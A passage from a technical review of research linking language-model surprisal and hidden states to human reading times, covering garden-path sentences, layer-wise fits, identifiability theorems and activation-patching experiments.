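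In Natural Stories, extrapolation error is almost uncorrelated with surprisal. Its effect on reading time there is weak in GPT-2 Small, with an AIC improvement of 2.5, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. Barenholtz also sorted the words into thirds on each measure. Compared with words that were low on both, words with high extrapolation error and low surprisal took about 0.8% longer to read, while words with high surprisal and low extrapolation error took about 4% longer. For a word that normally takes 300 ms, that is about 2 ms and 12 ms longer, respectively.

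The garden-path result is based on 24 items. The regression used 95,173 reading times, but extrapolation error depends only on the sentence and has at most a few hundred values in these data. If a few sentences with large errors were hard for some other reason, thousands of readers would slow down on them. To allow for this, Barenholtz gave each item its own baseline reading time (a by-item intercept), and the effect became weaker. Barenholtz replies that these intercepts also remove a real difference between items, because sentences that bend the path more should be harder. That may be true, but 24 items are too few to separate the two explanations. In Natural Stories, which has thousands of different words, the effect remained after a similar adjustment.

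Barenholtz also argues that readers respond to a change of direction, not just to the amount of change. The evidence comes from GPT-2, where larger extrapolation errors went with slower reading and larger movements of the hidden state went with faster reading. But this contrast disappeared in Pythia, the model family where extrapolation error had improved the fit most.

It is also doubtful that the hidden states have a direction to depart from. Barenholtz compared the direction of the fitted line with the actual step to the next word and found an average cosine of 0.44 in layer 6, ignoring the sign. Two random vectors would give about 0.03. But the state just before the new word is both the last state used to fit the line and the start of the step. As with curvature, this overlap would produce a cosine of −0.50, or 0.50 without the sign, even if the states were unrelated. For a line through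 five words, the same calculation gives 0.45, and Barenholtz found 0.39. One word later, the line and the step no longer share a state, and the cosine fell to about 0.10. Unrelated states would produce nearly the same pattern. Barenholtz accepts that the direction doesn't persist beyond one word and says the measure captures local continuity.

The formula for ĥ suggests another explanation for the effect on reading times. In the extrapolation error, the previous word's state, h₃, has a weight of 4/3, while the current word's state, h₄, has a weight of 1. If the states were unrelated and equally variable, h₃ would account for 53% of the average squared error and h₄ for 30%. An unusual previous word could therefore raise the error at the current word, where spillover would also slow the reader. Barenholtz controlled for the previous word's reading time but not its surprisal or frequency, and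 adding those two controls would be an easy way to test this explanation.

The self-paced reading times in the original release of the Natural Stories data were misaligned by one position, according to a notice dated May 12, 2025 on the download page, languageMIT's *Natural Stories Corpus*. The notice recommends rerunning analyses on the corrected data. Barenholtz's paper, published in June 2026, cites the 2018 description of the corpus and doesn't state which version it used. If it used the original release, each reading time belongs to a neighbouring word, and the Natural Stories results for both GPT-2 and Pythia need repeating. The garden-path data came from a separate experiment, so the error doesn't affect them.

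### Which layers fit people best?

Surprisal may also fit human reading data better when researchers calculate it from an earlier layer. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to calculate surprisal at every layer of 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters, and also used the tuned lens on 14 of them. It compared these surprisals with reading times, Maze task results and the N400. In the Maze task, people choose which of two words continues the sentence. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears.

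The table gives some of their tuned-lens results. A higher number means that surprisal improved the fit more, but numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Texts and human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 16.9 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 9.7 | 24.2 | 39.6 |
| ZuCo, gaze duration | 30.5 | 22.6 | 8.8 |
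| UCL, self-paced reading | 15.8 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| UCL, N400 | 11.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Filler sentences, self-paced reading | 8.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 8.9 | 12.9 | 14.0 |

Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that early layers match fast responses, such as gaze duration, and later layers match slower ones, such as Maze times. They also found that using large models' internal layers largely removes their poor fit. The filler sentences were an exception to the pattern, because later layers fitted even the fast measures better. The choice of lens also affects which layers fit best. For the UCL brain responses, these were the first fifth of the layers with the logit lens and the last fifth with the tuned lens.

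Their Natural Stories reading times probably came from the misaligned release, since they used the same data preparation as a 2024 paper. The misalignment didn't affect the Maze times, so it could have contributed to the contrast between those two rows. It can't explain the similar result for self-paced reading in the UCL texts.

Early layers may fit fast responses better than the final layer because they make less use of the wider context. Surprisal from early layers is closer to what one would calculate from pairs of adjacent words, and a reader's first look at a word may also depend mostly on the word and its immediate neighbours.

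Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, made the most direct comparison between the two methods. They trained regressions to predict eye-tracking times from the whole hidden state at each layer, and compared them with regressions that used surprisal. Their main model was mGPT, a multilingual decoder with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers per hidden state. They used one English dataset and another with texts in English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish.

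| Measure | Comparisons in which the best layer's hidden states had a lower average error than surprisal |
|---|---|
| First fixation duration | 5 of 6 |
| Gaze duration | 2 of 6 (both English) |
| Total reading time | 2 of 6 |

Hidden states predicted reading better than surprisal in half of the 18 comparisons, even though Tsipidi and colleagues reported the best of 24 layers for each. The second layer was usually the best for the first fixation. Early layers hold a lot of information about the word itself, so the regression may have learned which words people look at for longer while using little of the context.

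The hidden states also gave the regressions thousands of numbers for predicting human reading, while surprisal gave them only one. Testing an untrained network would show how much this difference matters, but Tsipidi and colleagues lacked the computing power to do so. Riccio and Maturo cite work by Lin and colleagues (2026) in which untrained networks reproduced much of the fit that hidden-state vectors achieve. Tsipidi and colleagues found that adding surprisal to the hidden states often improved the predictions, so the regressions had not recovered all of surprisal's useful information from the hidden states alone.

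Riccio and Maturo's resolution depth is a single number per word, so it makes a fairer test. They controlled for surprisal, entropy and the surprisal from the best earlier layer, and tested the predictions on new words. People spent longer on words that the model resolved late, and on the words after them. Averaged over all models and texts, resolution depth improved predictions by 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word, about 2% of the improvement from surprisal. The improvement disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers or used untrained networks.

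However, the gain for GPT-2 depended on one collection of texts, and the gain for Pythia depended on Natural Stories, for which Riccio and Maturo used the corrected data. When they treated the eight collections as a sample of all possible ones, the estimated average gain was 0.07 and not statistically significant. The order in which a model arrives at a prediction may contain information about reading that the final probability doesn't, but it adds very little.

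Intermediate layers have a clearer advantage in predicting brain activity. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) used functional MRI (fMRI) recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. fMRI tracks changes in blood flow across the brain, and Cheng and Antonello trained linear regressions to predict these changes from the hidden states of four decoders. In a 24-layer model, predictions were best at layer 17, where the model's next-token predictions began to improve sharply. In later layers, next-token predictions continued to improve, but brain predictions got worse.

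Cheng and Antonello argue that models resemble the brain because of how they combine words into more abstract features, rather than because they predict the next word. Across layers, the accuracy of the brain predictions correlated at 0.85 to 0.96 with an estimate of how many independent dimensions the hidden states occupy. This correlation could also arise because a regression can usually predict more from inputs that vary in more ways, whether or not the brain represents language as the model does.

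### Is surprisal insufficient in principle?

The garden-path shortfall has two possible explanations. Reading difficulty may depend on something other than a word's probability, or the model's probabilities may differ from the reader's. Surprisal is insufficient in principle only if the first explanation is correct. Three studies from 2026 provide evidence on which explanation is correct.

Timkey and colleagues tested one way the probabilities might differ. A reader who can keep only a few parses in mind might drop the correct one, which would make the disambiguating word seem much less probable. GPT-2 has no setting for the number of parses, so the researchers used recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit parse trees as they predict words. They trained 20 of these models and limited them to between 1 and 1,000 parses at a time.

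Limiting the number of parses increased the garden-path effect, which was generally largest with 2 to 10 parses. With a limit of one, the parses were so poor that the disambiguating word was surprising even in the control sentences. But every predicted slowdown was still far smaller than the human one, even when Timkey and colleagues removed all the parses that had the correct reading.

The models predict only a small garden-path effect because they assign the disambiguating word some probability even under the wrong reading. Suppose the word has a probability of 1/8 under the right reading and 1/1000 under the wrong one. Even if a model assigns the right reading no probability, the effect is only log₂(1000/8), or about 7 bits, which is 14 ms at 2 ms per bit. The study therefore rules out a limit on the number of parses as a sufficient explanation, at least for models of this kind. It leaves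 open whether the word is far less probable for people than for the models under the wrong reading.

Yoshida and colleagues showed that a language model's surprisal can predict most of the human slowdown on garden-path sentences. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on such sentences to make the reading times predicted from surprisal match human times. They then tested the models on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different disambiguating words. The fine-tuned GPT-2 Small predicted 73% of the human slowdown for MV/RR, 83% for NP/S and 73% for NP/Z, and it correctly ranked the three constructions by size of slowdown.

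The models generalised beyond their training sentences. After training on MV/RR sentences alone, GPT-2 Small predicted a slowdown of 51.5 ms for NP/S, up from 9.6 ms, and 48.9 ms for NP/Z, up from 18.1 ms. Fine-tuning on all three types also improved the fit to ordinary reading times in three other collections of texts, but it made the models worse at predicting text. GPT-2 Small's average surprisal on Natural Stories rose by about 0.6 bits per token, and its accuracy on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences fell from 82% to 80%.

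This weakens the argument that surprisal must be insufficient because every ordinary model has failed, but it doesn't show that surprisal is sufficient. Suppose the slowdown is caused by a separate process in which people reread and repair their interpretation. Training a model on their reading times would still raise its surprisal at the same words, so the model would predict the slowdown without its probabilities matching what people expect to read.

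Yoshida and colleagues tried the method on relative clauses to see whether it could imitate any reading difficulty at all. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". Many linguists attribute this to memory, because the reader has to connect the verb with a more distant noun. The best fine-tuned model captured only 22% of the difference, and the fit to ordinary reading usually got worse. So the method has some limits, at least with this amount of training data. But they warn that surprisal theory may be impossible to refute if researchers can train the probabilities in any way they like. One remedy they suggest is to allow only models trained on a realistic amount of ordinary text.

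Zhou and colleagues replace surprisal with the belief update over parse trees. Their parser assigns a probability to every possible tree for the whole sentence, with the unread words hidden, and recalculates the probabilities after each word. They measure the change with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ p (p/q)^(α−1)

Here q is the distribution before the word, p is the distribution after it, and α is a number the researcher chooses. Suppose the word lowers the probability of the wrong reading from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises that of the right reading from 0.1 to 0.8. The KL divergence, which is the limit as α approaches 1, is 1.97 bits. With α = 2 the result rises to 2.69 bits, because a higher α gives more weight to readings whose probability has risen sharply.

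This was the only measure in the study that put the three types of garden path in the right order. Higher values of α brought the predicted slowdowns closer to the human ones, but the predictions were still too small. Within each type, the measure was no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences were hardest. The surprisal values it was compared with came from a version of RoBERTa that Zhou and colleagues had adapted to predict the next word, so the comparison doesn't show how the measure would perform against surprisal from a standard decoder.

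Changing α alone can't close the gap, because a belief update can't exceed the word's surprisal at any value of α. Under Bayes' rule, a word with probability p(w) can raise the probability of an interpretation by a factor of at most 1/p(w). If belief updates explain the slowdown, each bit of grammatical revision must take people much longer than an ordinary bit of surprisal. Surprisal would then be insufficient in principle, because it weights both kinds of bits equally. But when Zhou and colleagues used ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time an update adds, the predicted garden-path slowdowns became even smaller. The results support a separate role for grammatical revision but don't show that each bit of it always adds the same amount of time.

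Rereading may account for much of the garden-path effect that surprisal leaves unexplained. Timkey and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study, also led by Timkey, in which surprisal explained the effect on trials where readers didn't go back to earlier words after reaching the disambiguating word. However, it greatly underestimated how often readers went back. Surprisal may therefore correctly predict how long it takes to read a word once, but a full account of garden paths would also need to predict when people reread and for how long.

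## Do models that give similar probabilities work alike inside?

Surprisal theory predicts reading difficulty from a word's probability alone, regardless of how a model computed it. Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020) call this property representation-agnosticism and consider it an advantage of the theory. They write that "the latent representation literally does not enter into the equation" (quoted by Buxó-Lugo and colleagues).

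Buxó-Lugo and colleagues reply that this hides important differences between models. In their view, surprisals from two models test the same hypothesis about readers only if both models compute them in functionally equivalent ways. They ran two experiments to show that popular models don't.

### Three models, layer by layer

The experiments compared GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, which are similar in size. The first experiment used 3,085 sentences missing their last word, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and the words people had suggested to complete them ("hive", "swarm"). Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used the logit lens to calculate the probability of each suggested word at every layer.

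The final-layer probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92, but the models reached them differently. Pythia's probabilities rose gradually from layer to layer, while those from GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed sharply at the last layer.

Even with a correlation of 0.92, two models can assign very different surprisals to some words. If the correlation is calculated from raw probabilities, the most probable words largely determine it. A word with a probability of 1/1,000 in one model and 1/100,000 in the other hardly affects the correlation, but its surprisal differs by 6.6 bits.

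The second experiment used 2,398 sentence openings from the Provo Corpus, a collection of texts often used in reading research. It measured lexicality, the share of a layer's ten most probable tokens that appear in a list of English words. One opening, about Easter Island's ecosystem, ends with "was suffering from the effects of". At layer 9, GPT-2's top ten contained eight common words (such as "the", "its" and "all"), a comma and a quotation mark, so its lexicality was 0.8. At layer 2, Pythia's top ten contained the word "course" and nine strings of brackets and other symbols, so its lexicality was 0.1.

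| Model | Lexicality from the first layers to the last |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Starts very low, rises quickly and levels off around layer 10 of 13 |
| RoBERTa | Starts high, falls in layers 6 to 8 and rises again |
| GPT-2 | Stays fairly high, drops just before the last layer and then rises sharply |

Lexicality doesn't measure how well the predictions fit the context. GPT-2's eight words would score the same after almost any opening.

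### How much of the difference comes from the logit lens?

GPT-2 and RoBERTa use one table of vectors both to embed tokens and to compute logits, while Pythia learns a separate table for each. This difference affects logit-lens results even when two models process a word in the same way.

Suppose that two models, A and B, both have the unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "hive" and (0, 1) for a bracket. Model A reuses these vectors as embeddings, so "hive" enters as (1, 0). Model B embeds "hive" as (0, 1), but its first layer swaps the two coordinates. The models are identical from then on, but at the input the logit lens gives the higher logit to "hive" in model A and to the bracket in model B.

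Separate input and output tables give the same token very different vectors. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared each token's two vectors in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. The average cosine was 0.012 in a version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. After the best linear transformation of one table, it rose to 0.574 and 0.518 respectively. So the logit lens should produce nonsense in Pythia's first layers, whatever those layers contain. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) suggests that rare tokens dominate the lens's early predictions probably because they make up most of the vocabulary.

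Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also attribute Pythia's low early lexicality to its separate tables. This difference in design doesn't show that Pythia's early layers contain less information about the next word.

Sharing a table doesn't make the logit lens reliable either. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the tuned lens, reports that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which shares its table, the average prediction in most layers diverged from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens corrected most of this bias, and its results varied less between separately trained models, so some of the variation under the logit lens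 came from the lens itself.

The tuned lens can rank models in the opposite order from lexicality. Lopardo and colleagues applied it to two versions of OLMo-1B. At the input, its predictions were 9.2 bits from the final ones in the version with a shared table and 7.0 bits in the version with separate tables. Based on lexicality, we would expect a model with a shared table to start closer to its final prediction. The two versions had somewhat different training data, so the tables may not be the only cause.

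One could find out how much GPT-2 and Pythia really differ by repeating the experiments with the tuned lens and including two training runs of the same model. Comparing the two runs would show how much layer profiles vary when the design is the same.

### When identical predictions require equivalent states

Identifiability theory studies which internal differences are possible between models with the same output. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out its main theorem for models like these. Let f(x) be the normalised final state after text x, and g(y) the unembedding vector of token y, so that

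p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Take a second model, f\* and g\*, with the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions. If both models give every token the same probability after every text, then

f(x) = A f\*(x)

for some invertible matrix A that is the same for all texts. The theorem requires a diversity condition: the differences between final states must span every dimension, and so must the differences between unembedding vectors. The two models can have different architectures before the final layer.

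The proof uses the same log-ratios that recover a state from its own distribution. Let L be a matrix whose columns are the differences g(y) − g(y₀) between suitably chosen tokens and a reference token y₀. The log-ratios of the probabilities are then Lᵀf(x) in one model and L\*ᵀf\*(x) in the other. The two must be equal, so multiplying both by the inverse of Lᵀ gives A.

The matrix A can stretch some directions and shrink others. For example, three tokens could have the unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) in model 1, and (0.5, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) in model 2.

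| Text | State in model 1 | State in model 2 | Logits in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | (4, 0.5) | 2, 1, 0 |
| Second | (4, 1) | (8, 0.5) | 4, 1, 0 |
| Third | (2, 3) | (4, 1.5) | 2, 3, 0 |

In model 1, the hidden state for the first text is at a Euclidean distance of 2 from each of the other two. In model 2, it is 4 from the second and 1 from the third. The models always make the same predictions, so different distances aren't enough to show that two models function differently. The same is true of differences in cosines and curvature.

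Some measurements carry over from one model to the other. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a version of the theorem that allows the unembedding to include a constant for each token. They point out that any linear probe on one model's final states has a counterpart on the other's, and the two probes give each text the same score. Mass-mean probes, which Li and Kim used to detect grammatical errors, don't have this property, because stretching the states changes how much each coordinate contributes to the score. Whitening removes the stretching and leaves at most a rotation or reflection, so Euclidean distances between whitened states would be the same in both models.

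The theorem doesn't apply to GPT-2 and Pythia, because they split text into different tokens and don't give identical probabilities. It also requires two models to give every token the same probability after every text, whereas equal surprisals show only that the models gave the same probabilities to the words that occurred.

### Why nearly identical predictions are not enough

Nielsen and colleagues also proved that two models can have almost the same output without having similar states. In their construction, all unembedding vectors have the same length, ρ, and each text's state is closest in direction to the vector of its most probable next token. To build the second model, they reassign the vectors to different tokens and move the states to match, so each text keeps the same most probable next token.

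As ρ increases, both models become almost certain of the same token, so the KL divergence between their predictions approaches zero, but their states don't change. The table includes the mean canonical correlation between the two models' states, which is 1 if the states are linear transformations of each other and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Length ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
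|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Two models can have a small KL divergence but different final states because improbable tokens barely affect the divergence. Suppose both models give "fish" a probability of 0.9998 after "Thanks for all the". One gives "help" 0.00019 and "advice" 0.00001, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The surprisal of "fish" is the same in both models, and the KL divergence between them is less than 0.001 bits. But the logit of "help" minus the logit of "advice" is 2.9 in one model and −2.9 in the other, so their final states must encode the two words differently.

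The construction shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens in training. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with only two numbers per state. In one training run, "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". The two runs had almost the same test loss, but their predictions were not close to identical, with a KL divergence above 1.1. In a separate experiment, wider networks learned more similar states.

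A later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, gives a condition that does guarantee similar final states. Let d² be the squared Euclidean distance between the two models' logits, averaged over texts, after subtracting each model's mean logit. Then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

where m is the number of dimensions and μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. If m is 10, μ is 0.5 and d² is 0.25, the correlation is at least 0.95. Every token counts equally in d², including those that almost never occur.

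A small KL divergence guarantees much less. If no token's probability is below τ in either model, d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so τ can be at most 1/50,257. Even with τ at that maximum, a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats guarantees only that d² is below about 2,400, a bound too weak to be useful.

The 2026 paper also tested this by training student models to copy a teacher that classified pictures of birds. Students that minimised the KL divergence from the teacher classified the birds at least as accurately as it did, but linear probes on their states identified attributes such as crest colour only slightly better than chance. Probes on one group of students that copied the teacher's logits came within 17 percentage points of probes on the teacher for the same attributes. However, the students that copied the logits also ended up with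 a lower KL divergence, so the two kinds of student weren't equally close copies.

These theorems cover only the final layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to earlier layers of models with the same design and optimal training. Their result requires the rest of the network to roughly preserve small distances. If it can stretch or shrink these distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the possible mismatch is proportional to √(2L + L²). This square root is 0.46 when L is 0.1. Decoders probably don't meet this condition closely, since some large changes to the hidden state barely affect their output.

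Nelson and colleagues also compared two training runs of Pythia-160M. After the best reordering of coordinates, the average distance between matching states was 0.219 of the width of the space. The best linear transformation reduced it to 0.131. So even two models with the same design and training data differ in ways that no linear transformation removes.

### Changing the input to compare models

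Two models that agree on the original sentences may respond differently when a researcher changes them. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues tested this in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) with 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families favoured one answer, then removed one sentence at a time and measured the change.

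The models agreed more on the answers than on which sentences supported them. Between a typical pair of models, r² (the share of variance that one model's values explain in the other's) was 0.718 for the original answers and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. Part of the agreement on answers came from both models tending to answer correctly. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 across all questions, but when the questions were split into two groups by their correct answer, it was 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. When both models in a pair answered correctly, r² could be higher for the sentence effects than for the answers.

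Hidden-state distances made the models look more alike than they were. Across the five open models that Chlenski and colleagues examined internally, removing a sentence moved the final state by similar amounts (median r² of 0.843). But the effect on the output also depends on how closely that movement aligns with the direction separating the two answers, and this alignment was much less similar across models (0.201). Attention patterns were even more similar than the distances (0.904), but they explained less than 1% of the variance in the sentences' effects.

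If two models give "fell" the same surprisal in "The horse raced past the barn fell", a researcher can compare their garden-path effects. Different effects would show that the models don't compute the same function. Equal effects would be stronger evidence of similar behaviour than a single matching surprisal, but they still wouldn't show that the models share a mechanism.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues' experiments therefore do not refute representation-agnosticism as a claim about surprisal, because that claim is compatible with any internal differences that leave the probabilities unchanged. Their objection is stronger against researchers who treat a good fit to reading times as evidence that people and models process sentences the same way.

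### Recovering geometry from behaviour

Researchers can also work in the other direction and estimate a model's hidden-state geometry from its answers. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tried this with eight chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, 5,000 common English nouns and over 17.5 million trials. They used two tasks from psychology:

- In forced choice, the model saw a noun and 16 others, and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 trials per noun, it compared that noun with each of the other 4,999 exactly once.
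- In free association, the model saw a noun and produced five related words of its own. Each model did this 126 times per noun.

Two nouns counted as behaviourally similar if they led to similar responses. Schiekiera and colleagues correlated these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' centred hidden states. For comparison, they also correlated them with similarities from two older models, BERT and FastText (which gives each word a fixed vector), and with the average hidden-state similarities from the other seven chat models. The table averages the results over models, layers and four ways of presenting the nouns.

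| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's hidden-state similarities |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice did better than free association even though both tasks produced about 600 usable responses per noun. In free association, most pairs of nouns share few responses, so their measured similarity is close to zero whether or not they are related. Forced choice limits the responses to the same 5,000 nouns and makes the model compare all of them.

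A correlation of 0.43 explains only about 18% of the variance in hidden-state similarity. Other models' hidden states predicted a model's geometry much better than its own answers did. This suggests that the models organise common nouns similarly, but it doesn't show that they use this organisation in the same way.

To isolate what was specific to each model, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted hidden-state similarities for nouns they hadn't used to fit the regression. Predicting from FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states together gave an average R² of 0.569. Adding forced choice raised it by 0.022, and adding free association raised it by 0.002. A model's choices therefore contain a little information about its own geometry that the other sources lack. Schiekiera and colleagues didn't test whether changing the hidden states would change the choices.

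## Does the model use the differences found in its hidden states?

A difference between hidden states can be large, or easy for a probe to detect, and still have no effect on what the model predicts. Grammaticality probes and distances between two versions of a garden-path sentence therefore don't show whether the model uses the differences. To test this, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and measure the effect on its output. They usually use surprisal or a closely related metric, so these experiments combine hidden-state analysis with surprisal.

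### A wide separation that the output ignores

Suppose that each of a model's final hidden states consists of two numbers. The first is 5 if the text contains a comma and −5 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the subject is singular and −1 if it is plural. The next token can only be "was" or "were". The logit of "was" equals the second number, and the logit of "were" equals minus that number.

| Change to the text | Movement of the hidden state | Distance | Probability of "was" |
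|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the comma | (5, 1) to (−5, 1) | 10 | stays at 0.88 |
| Make the subject plural | (5, 1) to (5, −1) | 2 | falls from 0.88 to 0.12 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the comma accounts for 96% of the variance in the hidden states. A probe could read either property perfectly, but neither the distances nor the probes would show that the prediction depends only on the subject.

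Real models are less extreme, but properties that a network uses equally can explain very different amounts of the variance in its hidden states. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy property was the value of one number, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5% (*Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

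To check that the network used both properties, the 2024 study calculated the average difference between hidden states with and without each one, then added multiples of that difference to the states. This could flip the network's answer about either property for every list without changing the other answer. The hard property needed a much smaller change to the states, so the shorter distance mattered no less to the output.

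The bias arose partly because networks learn easy properties first, and training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A hard property can also take several forms that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more directions. In transformers trained to answer questions about sentences from an artificial English grammar, a noun's identity explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. But the bias doesn't always favour simple properties. In some image networks, shape explained more variance than colour, even though the networks learned colour faster.

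This problem also affects comparisons between networks. In *Representation biases*, a network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Encryption is an extreme case, because some methods let a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so similarities among the stored values reveal almost nothing about the calculation.

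The same bias could affect garden-path studies, because the presence of a comma is a simpler property than the grammatical role of a noun. The distance between the hidden states for sentences with and without the comma could therefore mostly reflect the comma, even in a model whose predictions depend on the noun's role.

### Changing a hidden state during a run

The most common intervention is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. With the texts "The key" and "The keys", it works as follows:

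1. Run the model on "The keys" and save the hidden state at "keys" after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on "The key", but replace the hidden state at "key" after that layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish their computation.
4. Compare the next-token probabilities with those from an ordinary run on "The key".

A typical score is the logit difference between two tokens, which equals the difference between their surprisals. Suppose that "was" and "were" have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05 in the ordinary run. "Was" is eight times as probable as "were", a difference of 3 bits. If patching changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the difference becomes −1 bit, so the effect is 4 bits in favour of "were".

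Replacing the whole state has a drawback. In the final layer, it always produces the prediction for "The keys", because the next-token distribution depends on nothing else. This doesn't show which part of the difference matters. Researchers can instead change the state along one direction. If **b** is the original state, **s** is the saved state and **a** is a direction of length 1, the new state is

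**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**

In the two-number model, let **b** be (5, 1) and **s** be (−5, −1). Patching along (1, 0) moves the state by 10 without changing the prediction, whereas patching along (0, 1) reverses the prediction by moving the state only 2.

In a real model, nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by adjusting **a** until the patched model gives the answer that fits the second text, while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers also take the direction from a probe or, as in the experiments on curvature, from the path of the hidden states. Patching along a random direction is a useful control.

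### Editing a parse in GPT-2

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, used interventions to test whether GPT-2 relies on a partial parse of the sentence so far. They trained probes on GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL to predict the steps of a left-to-right parser, which at each step either links two words or moves on to the next word. After "Even though the band left the party", the crucial choice is whether to link "party" to "left" as its object.

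They compared three probes. The first used the distance between the two words' hidden states after a learned linear transformation. The second fed the two states into a small neural network. The third could use the hidden states of all the preceding words.

To edit a hidden state h towards a parsing step a, they repeatedly applied

ĥ = h + ε∇P(a | h)

where ε is a small number and the gradient ∇P points in the direction that raises the probe's probability for that step fastest. They then measured the surprisal of different continuations. "Went on" fits only the reading in which the party is a subject, so an edit towards that reading should lower its surprisal.

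Edits based on the neural-network probe had the predicted effect in several layers of both models. The largest effect was in layer 2 of the small GPT-2, where the surprisal of continuations that fit the subject reading fell by 3 bits, making them about eight times as probable. (The paper gives the fall as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20.) Eisape and colleagues nevertheless call their effects small in absolute terms. Results for the control continuations, which fit both readings or neither, were harder to interpret.

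Of the three probes, only the neural-network probe produced edits that changed GPT-2's predictions as expected. It had also recovered the links between words most accurately, although the probe that drew on all the preceding words had assigned the highest probabilities to the correct parsing steps. The failure of the distance-based probe's edits is a reason for caution about assuming that GPT-2 uses grammatical structure in the form of distances.

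### Features behind garden-path readings

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller looked for the parts of a hidden state that affect which reading a model prefers. They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoders to divide the models' internal vectors into features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a vector as a sum of directions:

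h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction learned in training, and each f is the strength of one feature. Most features are zero at any given token, which tends to make the others easier to interpret.

The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which fits the garden-path reading where the bill is the object of "signed", or with "was", which fits the correct reading. Hanna and Mueller scored the model's preference as the probability of the comma minus that of "was". For NP/S sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", they used a full stop instead of the comma. They then estimated how much the score would change if they set each feature to zero.

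In Pythia, this identified 65 influential features for NP/Z sentences and 155 for NP/S. Most of those in early layers responded to particular words, such as "the". Later layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. Features for both readings were active at the same time.

Next they changed several of these features at once. In NP/Z sentences, they strengthened the subject features at "bill", set the object features to zero and adjusted the end-of-clause features. This switched Pythia's preference from the comma to "was". The opposite changes reversed its preference in NP/S sentences, while changing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The results held on nearly 8,000 more sentences of each type.

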